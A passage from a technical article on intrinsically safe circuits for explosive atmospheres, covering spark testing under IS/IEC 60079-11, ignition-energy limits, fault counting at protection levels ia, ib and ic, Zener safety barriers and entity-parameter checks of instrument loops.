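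One side of the circuit under test connects to the wires and the other to the disc. The circuit closes when a wire touches the disc and opens when the wire leaves it, and either event may produce a spark. The standard uses "spark" for any such make or break, visible or not.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text sets out the procedure for a direct-current circuit:

1. The tester fills the chamber with the mixture for the equipment group: 8.3 per cent methane, 5.25 per cent propane, 7.8 per cent ethylene or 21 per cent hydrogen, in air.
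2. The tester checks the machine's sensitivity with a calibration circuit, a 24-volt supply and a 95-millihenry coil without an iron core. At a set current, which is 110 milliamperes for methane and 30 for hydrogen, the gas must ignite within 440 turns of the holder.
3. The tester connects the circuit under test, usually after raising its current or voltage by a safety factor, and runs the machine for 400 turns, half with each polarity. This takes five minutes.
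4. A single ignition fails the circuit.
5. The tester repeats the calibration. If the machine no longer ignites the gas as it should, the result is void and the test starts again.

An alternating-current circuit must complete 1,000 turns, or twelve and a half minutes, without igniting the gas. The second calibration matters because a machine with worn wires could fail to ignite the gas, allowing almost any circuit to pass.

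The tungsten wires need constant care because they are brittle and split at the ends. With one way of preparing the tips, a set lasts about 12,500 turns on average. A new disc should run for 20,000 turns in plain air, a little over four hours, so that its sensitivity settles. The ordinary machine is suitable only for currents up to 3 amperes and coils up to 1 henry. It also gives misleading results for a circuit that shuts itself off at the first spark, because the later sparks would not test the circuit. The tester has to modify such a circuit so that it delivers its worst output at every spark.

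### Working out the energy in a circuit

A designer can often skip the machine and use reference curves and tables in the standard, which come from a large number of earlier spark tests on simple circuits. One of the standard's examples is a 23.5-volt battery that feeds a 100-millihenry coil in a hydrogen atmosphere. A 300-ohm resistor protects the battery, and the coil itself has a resistance of 1,100 ohms. The current is 23.5 volts divided by 1,400 ohms, or 16.8 milliamperes, so the coil stores

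$$\tfrac{1}{2}LI^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 0.0168^2 = 14 \text{ microjoules}$$

The standard requires a safety factor of 1.5 under most of the fault conditions it considers. For a coil, the designer multiplies the current by 1.5, which gives 25.2 milliamperes. Stored energy is proportional to the square of the current, so it increases by a factor of $1.5^2$, or 2.25, to 32 microjoules. The curve for hydrogen allows 28.3 milliamperes through a coil of this size, or 40 microjoules, so the circuit passes.

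Two wires might also touch ahead of the coil. The resistor would then limit the current to 78 milliamperes, or 118 with the safety factor, which is below the table's limit of 275.

Now suppose that a capacitor of 0.1 microfarads replaces the coil. It charges to the full battery voltage and stores

$$\tfrac{1}{2}CU^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.0000001 \times 23.5^2 = 28 \text{ microjoules}$$

For a capacitor, the safety factor applies to the voltage. The energy also depends on the square of the voltage, so it again rises 2.25 times, to 62 microjoules. The capacitor is still within the table's limit, which at this voltage is 0.132 microfarads with the safety factor included. A circuit with both a coil and a capacitor needs a stricter check, because the energy in one can reinforce the spark from the other.

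### Why the limits differ from the minimum ignition energy

The capacitor passes the test while storing 62 microjoules, although a spark of 17 microjoules can ignite hydrogen under favorable conditions. The permitted energy also varies greatly with voltage. With no safety factor applied, the hydrogen table allows 600 microfarads at 6 volts (10,800 microjoules) but only 0.04 microfarads at 55 volts (about 60 microjoules).

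Experimenters who measure minimum ignition energies try to make ignition as easy as possible, with a well-chosen gap and electrodes that take little heat from the gas. But a capacitor at a few volts can discharge only between wires that touch or nearly touch, so the metal probably absorbs most of the heat before a ball of hot gas can form.

A circuit with only a battery and a resistor stores almost no energy of the kind these formulas describe, but the battery keeps feeding the spark for as long as the spark lasts. The standard therefore limits the current at each voltage. For hydrogen, again without a safety factor, the permitted current falls from 5 amperes at 12.1 volts to 68 milliamperes at 45 volts. Wheeler was right that a voltage limit alone is not enough, but over this wider voltage range a single current limit would not be enough either.

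Modern power supplies often limit the current electronically, but the electronics take a moment to respond to a short circuit, and extra energy gets through in the meantime. To measure this energy, engineers record the voltage and current on a fast oscilloscope, multiply them to get the power, and add up the power over the length of the surge. A surge at 24 volts and half an ampere has a power of 12 watts and delivers 20 microjoules in less than 2 microseconds.

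The table compares the surge limits with the stored energies needed for ignition, taken from the part of the coil curves where that energy does not depend on the coil's inductance. All figures are in microjoules.

| Equipment group | Test gas | Commonly quoted minimum ignition energy | Coil curve, no safety factor | Surge limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Methane | 280 | 525 | 260 |
| IIA | Propane | 250 | 320 | 160 |
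| IIB | Ethylene | 70 | 160 | 80 |
| IIC | Hydrogen | 17 | 40 | 20 |

The surge limits are about half the coil energies, but for ethylene and hydrogen they slightly exceed the minimum ignition energy. This is defensible because not all the energy leaving a power supply reaches the gas, and the standard describes the limits only as "sufficiently unlikely to cause an ignition". In some supplies, only the energy above the permitted steady output counts towards the limit. According to a note in the standard, there is limited information about the risk from such surges, and future editions may lower the limits.

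### Is there a threshold at all?

At the California Institute of Technology, Bane and Shepherd (2009), in *Statistical Analysis of Electrostatic Spark Ignition*, tested whether the minimum ignition energy is a strict threshold below which no spark can ignite a gas. They filled a vessel of about 12 litres with hydrogen, oxygen and argon, in mixtures used for testing aircraft parts, and discharged a small capacitor across a gap of 1 to 2 millimetres. They estimated the spark's energy by subtracting the energy left in the capacitor after the discharge from the energy stored before it. They used a pressure sensor, a thermocouple and a high-speed camera to detect ignition.

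Each spark gave a yes or a no. Bane and Shepherd fitted the results with a logistic curve, which gives the probability of ignition at each energy $E$:

$$P(E) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 E)}}$$

They chose the constants $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to make the observed results most likely. A true threshold would make this curve almost a vertical step, but the fitted curves rise more gradually. The energy that gave a 50 per cent chance of ignition was 952 microjoules for the mixture with 5 per cent hydrogen, 351 for 6 per cent and 143 for 7 per cent.

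In the 5 per cent mixture, the energies of sparks that ignited the gas overlapped widely with those of sparks that did not. Bane, Shepherd and colleagues report in *Statistical Analysis of Electrostatic Spark Ignition of Lean H2-O2-Ar Mixtures* that one spark of 790 microjoules ignited the gas and another of 1,022 did not. The curves for the other two mixtures were much narrower and came closer to a threshold. All three mixtures contained little hydrogen, and at such low concentrations a difference of one percentage point changes the required energy by a factor of two or three. The width of the curve for the 5 per cent mixture is therefore a poor guide to the richer mixtures used in the spark test apparatus.

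The length of the spark also mattered. In the 6 per cent mixture, a spark of 1.5 millimetres had an even chance of igniting the gas at 351 microjoules. In tests with longer sparks, the median was 741 microjoules at a length of 3 millimetres. Bane and colleagues concluded that using minimum ignition energies to judge hazards is "seriously flawed". That seems too strong for intrinsic safety, because sparks from wires that have just parted are short, and longer sparks generally needed more energy, so a limit taken from short sparks is conservative.

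Nobody knows what probability of ignition the classic figures represent. Many of them come from work at the US Bureau of Mines in the 1940s and 1950s. Some later researchers took these older values to mean a 1 per cent chance of ignition, but Bane and Shepherd checked the original reports and found no mention of probability and too little information about the number of tests to calculate one.

### What a pass proves

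The standard's reference curves are based on the probability of ignition, so a circuit that complies with them can still ignite the gas in the test apparatus, and one that passes the test can fall outside the curves. The Bureau of Indian Standards text attributes this to variation in the apparatus's sensitivity, which can change if the wires are bent or frayed or if there is a coating of cadmium.

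The calibration rules show how much variation the standard allows. The machine must ignite the gas at a specified current. If a tester suspects that the machine is too sensitive, there is also a lower current at which it must not ignite the gas. The energies below are calculated for the 95-millihenry coil.

| Group | Must ignite at | Energy in coil | Must not ignite at | Energy in coil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
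| I | 110 mA | 575 µJ | 87 mA | 360 µJ |
| IIA | 100 mA | 475 µJ | 79 mA | 296 µJ |
| IIB | 65 mA | 201 µJ | 51 mA | 124 µJ |
| IIC | 30 mA | 43 µJ | 23 mA | 25 µJ |

A machine in good order may give either result at currents between the two, and the energy varies by a factor of at least 1.6 across that range. The safety factor of 2.25 on energy is only somewhat larger.

The number of sparks also limits what the test can show. The standard assumes four sparks per turn, or 1,600 in a run of 400 turns. If none of them ignites the gas, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of ignition is below about 1 in 530 per spark, which would be a poor guarantee for a switch used every day.

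The safety factor provides most of the reassurance, because the probability of ignition falls steeply as the current falls. In one of the standard's examples, one spark in 5 from a simple circuit ignites the gas at a safety factor of 2.5, but only one in 1,600 does at 1.5. If the same trend continued down to the circuit's real current, the probability would fall roughly another hundredfold.

Annex F of the standard uses this steepness to assess electronically limited supplies, for which raising the current or voltage may be impractical. The aim is to show that the chance of ignition in the real gas is below 1.16 in a million per spark. Testing this directly would require about 2.6 million sparks without an ignition, running the machine for more than five days and replacing the wires about 50 times.

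The tester instead uses mixtures that ignite more easily than the real gas. For a mine circuit, for example, 52 per cent hydrogen in air ignites at about two-thirds of the calibration current for methane, giving a safety factor of 1.5. After a first run of 400 turns without ignition at that factor, the tester makes three longer or harsher runs and counts the ignitions. If any of these three runs produces no ignition, the supply passes. Otherwise, the tester repeats the runs with a reference circuit made up of a plain laboratory supply and a resistor, set to the same voltage and current. The standard gives one example of a pass and one of a fail.

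| Safety factor | Sparks | Ignitions, circuit that passes | Ignitions, circuit that fails | Ignitions, reference circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16,000 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 1.67 | 1,600 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 160 | 80 | 1 | 32 |

The circuit that passes ignited the gas 90 times and the one that fails only 8 times. But as the safety factor dropped from 2.5 to 1.5, the passing circuit's probability of ignition fell 8,000-fold, compared with 320-fold for the reference circuit and 17-fold for the failing circuit. The passing circuit should therefore be much less likely to cause an explosion in the real gas, where the safety factor is 1.

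The reasoning is sound, but the counts are small, and the annex expressly leaves out the margin of error. If the failing circuit's true ignition rates were exactly those in the table, it would pass about 60 per cent of the time when a tester repeated the three runs, because at least one of the two shorter runs would produce no ignition.

### Hot surfaces

A circuit can also ignite gas without a spark, by heating a wire or component. Whether the gas ignites then depends mainly on the surface temperature. A component that gives off 0.75 watts releases 17 microjoules every 23 microseconds, but it doesn't necessarily ignite hydrogen, because the heat spreads out instead of building up in one small ball of gas.

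A circuit could pass the spark test and still contain a dangerously hot wire. At 13 volts, the hydrogen table allows about 2 amperes, even with the safety factor. But a copper wire 0.05 millimetres thick must carry no more than 1.04 amperes to meet temperature class T4, which limits surfaces to 135°C.

Gases rank differently by ignition temperature than by the spark energy needed to ignite them. Hydrogen ignites from a very weak spark, but a hot surface has to reach about 560°C to ignite it. Ether vapour needs roughly ten times as much spark energy as hydrogen, yet it can ignite at about 170°C. Equipment labels such as "IIC T4" therefore give the gas group (IIC) and the temperature class (T4) separately.

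Very small parts are allowed to run hotter than larger ones because they heat only a little gas, and that gas loses its heat quickly, just as the gas heated by a small spark does. In class T4, a component with a surface area of less than 20 square millimetres may reach 275°C, which is why the fine wire can carry as much current as it does.

Dust has the opposite effect, because a layer of it traps heat. For equipment that dust may bury to any depth, the standard allows a limit on power instead of a temperature measurement. No component may give off more than 750 milliwatts in surroundings of up to 40°C, or 550 milliwatts at 100°C. The continuous short-circuit current must also stay below 250 milliamperes so that thin wires and circuit-board tracks do not overheat.

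## Which faults an intrinsically safe circuit must survive

A spark test covers only the circuit connected to the test machine. In service, a diode can fail or a loose wire can let in current from the mains, and the altered circuit may produce stronger sparks. BIS's *IS/IEC 60079 (Part 11)* (2023), the Indian edition of IEC 60079-11, requires an intrinsically safe circuit to stay safe only in normal operation and under "specified fault conditions". Those conditions include a limit on how many well-made parts fail at once.

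### Levels ia, ib and ic

The standard grades circuits into three levels of protection. Circuits must meet level ia where explosive gas may be present all the time, at least ib where it is likely to appear in normal operation, and at least ic where it should appear only rarely and briefly.

The levels differ in which faults an assessor must assume. A fault is countable if the part that fails meets the construction rules, and non-countable if it does not. The table gives the safety factor against spark ignition that the circuit needs in each case.

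| Faults present together | ia | ib | ic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| The worst combination of non-countable faults | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| The same, plus any one countable fault | 1.5 | 1.5 | Not required |
| The same, plus any two countable faults | 1.0 | Not required | Not required |

With two countable faults, an ia circuit may therefore have no margin below the limit. Sparks near the limit occasionally ignite the gas, so the protection is weakest when the most parts have failed. An ic circuit has no margin even when everything works, and the assessor assumes no faults when checking its surface temperatures.

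If one failure causes others, the standard counts the whole chain as a single fault. For example, if a diode short-circuits and burns out the resistor feeding it, both failures together count as only one of the two faults that an ia circuit must survive.

### Why poorly built parts get the harsher assumption

In ia and ib circuits, a part on which safety depends must generally run at no more than two-thirds of its manufacturer's maximum current, voltage and power, both in normal use and under the assumed faults. If the part meets this rule and the construction rules for its type, its failure is a countable fault. Otherwise, the assessor must assume that it and all other parts that don't meet the rules fail in the most dangerous combination.

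The standard calls these faults "non-countable" because it sets no limit on their number, not because they are too small to matter. A limit of two makes sense only if each failure is rare. Suppose a circuit has ten parts that fail independently, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty at any given time. The chance that three or more are faulty together is about 1 in 8 million. If overloading raises each part's chance to 1 in 10, the chance of three or more faults rises to 7 per cent.

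The rule also lets manufacturers use cheap, ordinary parts for most of an instrument, including its display and signal processing. There can be any number of these parts, as long as the circuit stays safe when all of them fail in the worst way.

### Gaps and other infallible parts

Dirt, damp or a stray strand of wire can connect two conductors, so the standard also sets how far apart they must be. For peak voltages up to 375 volts, which covers 250-volt mains, ia and ib circuits need an air gap of 6 millimetres wherever safety depends on the separation.

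| Width of the air gap | What the assessor assumes |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 mm (a third of the requirement) | A short circuit across it is a non-countable fault |
| 2 mm to just under 6 mm | A short circuit across it is a countable fault |
| 6 mm or more | It never fails |

Solid insulation needs to be only 1 millimetre thick at the same voltage. A second table allows smaller gaps on protected circuit boards. For these boards, the boundary between countable and non-countable faults is half the required distance instead of a third. In an ic circuit, any gap narrower than the full distance is normally treated as a non-countable fault.

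A part or gap is "infallible" if it meets rules strict enough that the assessor may ignore a particular kind of failure. A connector in an ia circuit is infallible against losing contact if it has three independent pins in parallel, each able to carry the full current. A single wire is infallible if it is at least 0.5 millimetres thick and either has less than 50 millimetres of unsupported length or is fixed close to its connection.

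The assumption can cover one kind of failure but not another. The standard assumes that the resistance of a suitable film or wire-wound resistor never falls, but the resistor may still fail by breaking the circuit, which is a countable fault. In 1916, a closed second winding weakened the spark of a mine bell. The assessor need not consider that the modern equivalent might break if it is a seamless metal tube or bare wire soldered into a continuous loop.

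### A Zener barrier with mains voltage on the safe side

In many plants the control computer is in a safe area and the instruments are in the hazardous one. A barrier in the safe area limits the voltage and current that can reach the instruments. Towle (1996), in *Shunt-Diode Safety Barriers and Galvanic Isolators*, dates the type described here to the late 1950s, when chemical plants began to use computers for process control. The barrier removes the need to certify the computer, which is complex, needs to be flexible and contains enough power to be dangerous.

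A fuse carries current into the barrier from the safe side. After the fuse, Zener diodes, which conduct heavily only above a set voltage, connect the line to earth. A resistor then carries the signal out to the hazardous area. Eaton's *MTL700 and 700P range of shunt-diode safety barriers* (2017) lists a model with a 50-milliampere fuse, a 28-volt limit and a resistor of at least 300 ohms. In normal use, at up to 25.5 volts, almost no current leaks through its diodes.

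Suppose a wiring mistake puts 250-volt mains on the safe-side terminal. The diodes pass the current to earth and hold the line at no more than 28 volts while the fuse blows. If somebody short-circuits the wires in the hazardous area at that moment, the resistor limits the current to

$$I = \frac{28}{300} = 0.093 \text{ amperes}$$

or 93 milliamperes. Once the fuse has blown, the mains can no longer supply any current.

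The fuse protects the diodes. The standard assumes that a fuse can carry 1.7 times its rated current indefinitely, which is 85 milliamperes here. At that current and 28 volts, a single diode would give off 2.4 watts, so under the two-thirds rule it needs a rating of about 3.6 watts. The diodes must also survive the much larger surge before the fuse opens. The patent *Electrical barrier device* describes limiting this surge so that the fuse protects the diodes "under all foreseen fault conditions".

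The next table is for an ia barrier with these ratings and two parallel diode paths, each able to limit the voltage by itself. In every case, mains voltage is present on the barrier's safe-area side.

| What has failed in the barrier | Highest output voltage | Highest output current |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 V | 93 mA |
| One diode path has broken | 28 V | 93 mA |
| One diode path has short-circuited | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
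| The resistor has broken | 0 | 0 |
| One diode path and the resistor have broken | 0 | 0 |
| Both diode paths have broken (excluded) | About 350 V at the peak | More than 1 A until the fuse blows |

The faults in the last row would be dangerous because the current is far above the hydrogen limit. An ia circuit has to survive any two countable faults, but the standard doesn't require a third diode path because it treats two parallel paths as infallible in limiting the voltage. For a barrier with only two diodes or diode chains, this holds only if they have passed the standard's routine tests. The assessor applies countable faults to one path and assumes that the other still works.

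The 2011 edition allowed for the failure of one diode, but the circuit-board tracks connecting the diodes to earth had to be infallible. The 2023 edition extended the allowance to a whole path. IEC's *Interpretation Sheet 4* (2025) confirms that countable faults may affect any component, track or connection in one path, but not in the other, while non-countable faults still apply to both. This lets manufacturers use less robust tracks and makes the independence of the two paths more important. Further sheets, issued in September 2025 and July 2026, deal with measuring surges and reading a limit curve, and do not change how assessors count faults.

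### The highest voltage on the safe side

The 250 volts in this example is the barrier's $U_m$, the highest voltage that can reach its safe-side terminals without making the hazardous side unsafe. The assessor assumes that any voltage up to $U_m$ may appear at those terminals, so nobody has to examine how the computer might fail. Eaton specifies 250 volts, measured relative to earth, for all the barriers in its manual.

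Above $U_m$, the barrier might still survive, but the certificate no longer shows that the circuit is safe. The fuse might keep conducting through an arc after its wire has melted, the diodes might overheat, or current might jump a gap sized for a lower voltage. A cabinet that also contains a 690-volt motor supply, which is about 400 volts relative to earth, could expose the barrier to a voltage above $U_m$.

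The standard makes an exception for short surges. IEC's *Corrigendum 1* (2023, corrected version May 2026) explains that brief peaks above $U_m$ "do not need to be taken into account". The exclusion is practical because supply lines often carry such peaks, but it leaves lightning and switching surges to other protective devices.

Some equipment relies on an even lower voltage. The standard gives the example of a data port with a $U_m$ of 250 volts but no more than 6 volts between any two of its pins. The manufacturer may assess the port's circuit at 6 volts if the certificate allows connection only to equipment that meets an electronics safety standard. This leaves the designer with less to consider, but safety then depends on the user following that restriction.

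$U_m$ also does not account for energy that reaches the hazardous area by another route. Towle describes a faulty motor whose current returns through the metal structure of the plant. This creates a voltage between the barrier's earth and the earth near a temperature sensor, and the insulation at the sensor may break down. The barrier limits what comes from the computer, but this does not limit the resulting spark. Towle considers galvanic isolators less vulnerable where such faults or lightning are likely. These transfer power and signals across a layer of insulation, without a direct electrical connection.

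### Counting faults instead of calculating their probability

An ia circuit must stay within its ignition limits for every voltage up to $U_m$, every combination of non-countable faults and every choice of up to two countable faults. A circuit with 40 possible countable faults has 821 such choices (one with no faults, 40 with one fault and 780 with two), and in practice an engineer looks for the worst few.

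As with a cap on a plant's inventory, the engineer does not have to predict which faults will occur, or why. But the claim of intrinsic safety holds only if no more than two countable faults are present together, the infallible parts do not fail in the ways the standard excludes, and the voltage stays within $U_m$, which a 400-volt supply would exceed.

Under the standard, assessors of ia and ib circuits must assume that a failed integrated circuit can have any combination of short and open circuits between its external connections. An eight-pin chip has 4,140 possible patterns of joined and separate pins, and a designer cannot dismiss any of them by showing that it is rare. Many other safety systems rely on estimates of how often parts fail. The standard forbids this approach for integrated circuits, and compliance with IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, is not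 enough to demonstrate intrinsic safety.

Counting faults requires no failure data, which may go out of date when a manufacturer changes a chip. However, the assessor gives likely and very unlikely faults the same weight, and the result contains no estimate of the remaining risk. The choice of two faults still depends on an informal judgement that three at once would be rare enough to accept.

That judgement is weaker if faults can go unnoticed. A blown fuse stops the signal, so somebody will probably investigate, but a broken diode path doesn't affect the signal, and the barrier could stay in use for years with only one working path. Two faults can therefore be present together without having happened at the same moment.

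A shared defect would matter even more. If each path has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken and the paths fail independently, both will be broken in one barrier in a million. If a manufacturing error also breaks both paths in one barrier in 100,000, the total rises to about 11 in a million, 10 of them from the shared error. Testing the diodes before sale helps catch such errors, but fault counting does not depend on how likely they are.

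### Programmable parts

Many modern instruments contain a microprocessor, which could in principle monitor the current and switch it off when it rises too high. The standard does not accept this as protection in ia and ib circuits. The failure of a programmable component, such as a microprocessor, programmable logic or a memory chip, is always a non-countable fault, however well the manufacturer has tested its program.

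Under this rule, an ia gas detector must remain unable to ignite the gas whatever its processor does to the signals on its pins, so a programming error can cause a false reading but cannot remove the limit on its spark energy. However, when assessors apply the standard to determine the temperature around other components, they assume that programmable parts work normally.

The rules for ic circuits are less strict. A program may set the voltage at which a hardware regulator holds the output, or the threshold of a protective switch that short-circuits the supply. But the program may not trigger that switch, and safety may not depend on the program reacting to a change that could cause a dangerous spark.

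The international text behind the Bureau of Indian Standards edition now has six interpretation sheets. One from August 2024 covers a borderline case, the digital potentiometer, which is an adjustable resistor that may read its setting from memory only at start-up. The sheet classes it as programmable, so an ia or ib circuit cannot rely on it. A version whose value the manufacturer fixes permanently, for example by laser trimming, is acceptable if it does not read its setting from reprogrammable memory and the user cannot change it. For the next edition, the committee is considering specific requirements for parts that read memory at start-up.

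### How circuits lose their protection in service

An assessor certifies the design, but the plant has to keep the equipment as built. Fitting the wrong fuse can make a circuit unsafe, as adding cells to a mine bell's fading battery could. If a technician replaced the example's 50-milliampere fuse with a 250-milliampere one, the new fuse could carry 425 milliamperes indefinitely. A single 28-volt diode would then have to give off about 12 watts, more than three times its required rating, and could burn out.

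The standard requires manufacturers to seal barriers so that nobody can repair them or replace the parts on which safety depends. Towle notes that sealed barriers are disposable, and that plants which expect frequent damage may want to consider barriers with replaceable fuses. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes such barriers, warns users not to change the fuse in a live circuit unless they know the location is free of explosive gas.

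Replacement batteries can cause a similar problem because some designs, like the mine bells, rely on the battery's internal resistance to limit the current. The standard requires a warning label on equipment with user-replaceable batteries.

A barrier can also lose its earth connection through corrosion or a loose screw. The diodes then cannot divert the current to earth, and a mains fault on the safe side can raise the wires in the hazardous area to mains voltage relative to the surrounding metalwork. A spark from one of those wires to the plant's structure could ignite the gas, even though the barrier's fuse, diodes and resistor are all sound.

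A poor earth connection is also dangerous, because the fault current produces a voltage across it. Towle recommends keeping that voltage below 10 volts and the connection's resistance at about 0.1 ohm. At that resistance, a fault current of 100 amperes produces 10 volts. If corrosion raises the resistance to 1 ohm, 10 amperes produces the same voltage.

The standard requires the barrier to have a suitable terminal and either a thick earth wire or two separate thinner ones. Towle suggests that plant operators consider a second lead to monitor the connection. Pepperl+Fuchs tells installers who earth a barrier through its mounting rail to remove any corrosion, check that the rail conducts and keep the resistance to earth below 1 ohm. These instructions show what manufacturers expect to go wrong, but not how often it does.

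Added equipment can also defeat the protection. An extra instrument or a longer cable may store more energy than the assessor allowed for. The wrong battery charger may also make a portable instrument unsafe. Some manufacturers put part of the protective circuit in the charger, and the certificate must then name that charger. A different charger with the same plug could damage the instrument's protective parts in a safe area, and a worker might then carry the instrument into the gas without noticing the damage.

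## Checking a circuit built from separately certified parts

A barrier from one manufacturer often feeds a pressure transmitter from another, although no laboratory has tested the two together. An engineer can still show that the circuit is intrinsically safe by comparing the devices' entity parameters, a few numbers listed on their certificates. The comparison is simple with one power source but harder with two. For networks of instruments, two newer schemes replace the calculation with fixed limits.

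### The five comparisons

The barrier's parameters describe the most it can deliver and the most energy storage an installer may connect to it. The transmitter's parameters describe the most it can receive and what it adds to the circuit. The table paraphrases the definitions in the Bureau of Indian Standards text.

| Quantity | Source, such as a barrier | Field device, such as a transmitter |
|---|---|---|
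| Voltage | $U_o$, the highest it can put out | $U_i$, the highest it can receive and stay safe |
| Current | $I_o$, the highest it can put out | $I_i$, the highest it can receive and stay safe |
| Power | $P_o$, the highest it can put out | $P_i$, the highest it can receive and stay safe |
| Capacitance | $C_o$, the most an installer may attach | $C_i$, the device's own, as it appears at the terminals |
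| Inductance | $L_o$, the most an installer may attach | $L_i$, the device's own, as it appears at the terminals |

A transmitter can contain larger capacitors than $C_i$ suggests, as long as its internal circuit stops them from discharging into the wires outside.

The cable also stores energy, so the engineer adds its capacitance $C_c$ and inductance $L_c$ to the device's. The circuit passes if

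$$U_o \le U_i, \qquad I_o \le I_i, \qquad P_o \le P_i$$

$$C_i + C_c \le C_o, \qquad L_i + L_c \le L_o$$

A GE manual for a fieldbus instrument gives the first three conditions in the same form. Some certificates omit a parameter because the device's safety does not depend on it.

### One loop worked through

The 28-volt barrier described earlier can deliver at most 93 milliamperes, through its 300-ohm resistor. It delivers the most power to a load that also has 300 ohms, when the voltage and current are both half their maximum:

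$$P_o = \frac{U_o I_o}{4} = \frac{28 \times 0.093}{4} = 0.65 \text{ watts}$$

In a worked example on instrumentation.co.za, the limits are 83 nanofarads of capacitance and 4.2 millihenries of inductance, which are typical for this kind of barrier with hydrogen. The transmitter below is invented but has typical ratings.

| Quantity | Barrier | Transmitter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 28 V | 30 V | Passes |
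| Current | 93 mA | 200 mA | Passes |
| Power | 0.65 W | 0.9 W | Passes |
| Capacitance | 83 nF | 12 nF | Leaves 71 nF for the cable |
| Inductance | 4.2 mH | 0.01 mH | Leaves 4.19 mH for the cable |

IEC 60079-25 is the standard for whole circuits. A draft of its third edition, IEC (2020), lets engineers assume 200 picofarads and 1 microhenry per metre for ordinary two- or three-core cable. At those values, the capacitance limit allows 71 nF ÷ 0.2 nF per metre = 355 metres of cable, and the inductance limit allows 4,190 metres. The cable can therefore be at most 355 metres long.

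The inductance limit is also stricter than it needs to be, because a longer cable has more resistance, which reduces the current. Suppose a cable has inductance $l$ and resistance $r$ per metre, and somebody short-circuits its far end. With a barrier of resistance $R$, the energy stored in $x$ metres of cable is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,l x\left(\frac{U_o}{R + r x}\right)^2$$

The energy stored in the cable's inductance is greatest when the cable's resistance equals the barrier's, and the maximum is $lU_o^2/(8rR)$. With a safety factor of 2.25 on energy and hydrogen's limit of 40 microjoules, the inductance is acceptable at any cable length if the cable's ratio of inductance to resistance, $l/r$, is no more than about 54 microhenries per ohm. IEC allows engineers to assume 30 microhenries per ohm for ordinary cable, so only capacitance limits the cable length in this loop.

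### When capacitance and inductance occur together

The limits of 83 nanofarads and 4.2 millihenries each apply to a circuit in which the other quantity is negligible. In a circuit with both at their limits, the capacitor would store 33 microjoules at 28 volts and the coil 18 microjoules at 93 milliamperes. The capacitor releases its energy when wires touch, and the coil releases its energy when they separate. A bouncing contact can touch and separate within tens of microseconds, before the gas has cooled, so as much as 51 microjoules might contribute to one ignition. When a short circuit opens, the coil can also charge the capacitor above the supply voltage, to about 31 volts in this case.

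IEC 60079-25 has a separate clause on this combination. The usual rule concerns "lumped" capacitance and inductance, which are in components rather than spread along the cable. If both exceed 1 per cent of the source's limits, the engineer halves $C_o$ and $L_o$. In this example, that cuts the maximum stored energy to 25 microjoules, less than the capacitor alone could store under the original limit.

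The rule does not apply to the first transmitter because its inductance of 0.01 millihenries is only about 0.2 per cent of $L_o$. Another model might have the same capacitance but an inductance of 0.5 millihenries, which is 12 per cent of $L_o$.

| | First transmitter | Second transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted capacitance | 83 nF | 41.5 nF |
| Left for the cable | 71 nF | 29.5 nF |
| Length allowed by capacitance | 355 m | 147 m |
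| Permitted inductance | 4.2 mH | 2.1 mH |
| Left for the cable | 4.19 mH | 1.6 mH |
| Length allowed by inductance | 4,190 m | 1,600 m |
| Longest cable | 355 m | 147 m |

The cable length falls by more than half because the transmitter takes the same 12 nanofarads out of a smaller allowance.

The rule is a convenient approximation. A transmitter with 41 microhenries could have 355 metres of cable and one with 43 microhenries only 147, although their risks are almost the same. The 2023 edition of the equipment standard also allows a more exact assessment to show that a particular combination of capacitance and inductance keeps its safety factor. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, the certificate or other documentation must then state that the values apply to the combination.

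### Why the assessors need not see each other's circuits

The barrier's certificate allows for the worst faults inside the barrier and the worst permitted load outside it, including a short circuit. The transmitter's certificate allows for the worst faults inside the transmitter and any source within its input limits. Neither assessor needs the other's circuit diagram. A plant choosing among 30 barrier models and 200 instrument models has 6,000 possible pairs, which need only 230 certificates.

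The method also depends on a simple rule for combining each quantity. If the circuit has one source and the device feeds no energy back, the source's maximum voltage, current and power are the maximums for the whole circuit. Parallel capacitances add, as do series inductances, so the engineer can total each.

Checking the parts separately is stricter than checking the whole. A barrier and a transmitter at level ia must each remain safe with two countable faults, so the pair can have four at once. IEC also lets an engineer who has all the necessary information count faults once across the whole system, which it acknowledges is less stringent but considers safe enough. Either way, the circuit has the lowest level of protection of any of its parts, so an ia transmitter connected to an ib barrier forms an ib system.

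Other parts can go between the source and the device. Pepperl+Fuchs describes a surge protector that passes on the source's voltage, current and power limits unchanged but reduces $C_o$ by 2 nanofarads and $L_o$ by 100 nanohenries. In the example loop, losing 2 nanofarads would shorten the maximum cable length by only ten metres. But this protector accepts no more than 24 volts, so it would fail the first comparison with a 28-volt barrier.

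Instrumentation.co.za warns that a barrier does not make an uncertified device safe. The barrier limits how fast energy enters the device but not how much can build up there. A 10-microfarad capacitor charged to 28 volts stores about 3,900 microjoules, nearly 100 times the hydrogen limit for a coil, and this barrier could charge it in about a hundredth of a second. Thermocouples and other "simple apparatus" with well-defined electrical properties don't need a certificate, but the engineer still has to include them in the assessment.

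### Two sources on one circuit

With two sources, comparing each one separately with the transmitter is not enough, because their currents can add in parallel and their voltages can add in series. The table shows the effect of connecting two of the barriers.

| Connection | Highest voltage | Highest current | Highest power | Hydrogen limit on current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One barrier | 28 V | 93 mA | 0.65 W | 120 mA |
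| Two in parallel | 28 V | 186 mA | 1.3 W | 120 mA |
| Two in series | 56 V | 93 mA | 1.3 W | Below 68 mA |

The limit of 120 milliamperes includes the safety factor. The limit of 68 milliamperes is for 45 volts and doesn't include the safety factor, so the limit at 56 volts is even lower. Each barrier passes alone, but both pairs fail, and both could deliver more power than the transmitter's 0.9-watt limit. The permitted inductance for the parallel pair would also fall to about a quarter of the value for one barrier, because doubling the current quadruples the energy stored in a coil.

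IEC 60079-25 gives guidance on sources in series, sources in parallel and sources that nobody meant to connect. Damage to a cable that carries several circuits could cause an accidental connection. IEC therefore divides such cables into three types:

- Type A has a conducting screen around each circuit.
- Type B is fixed in place and protected against damage, and carries no circuit above 60 volts.
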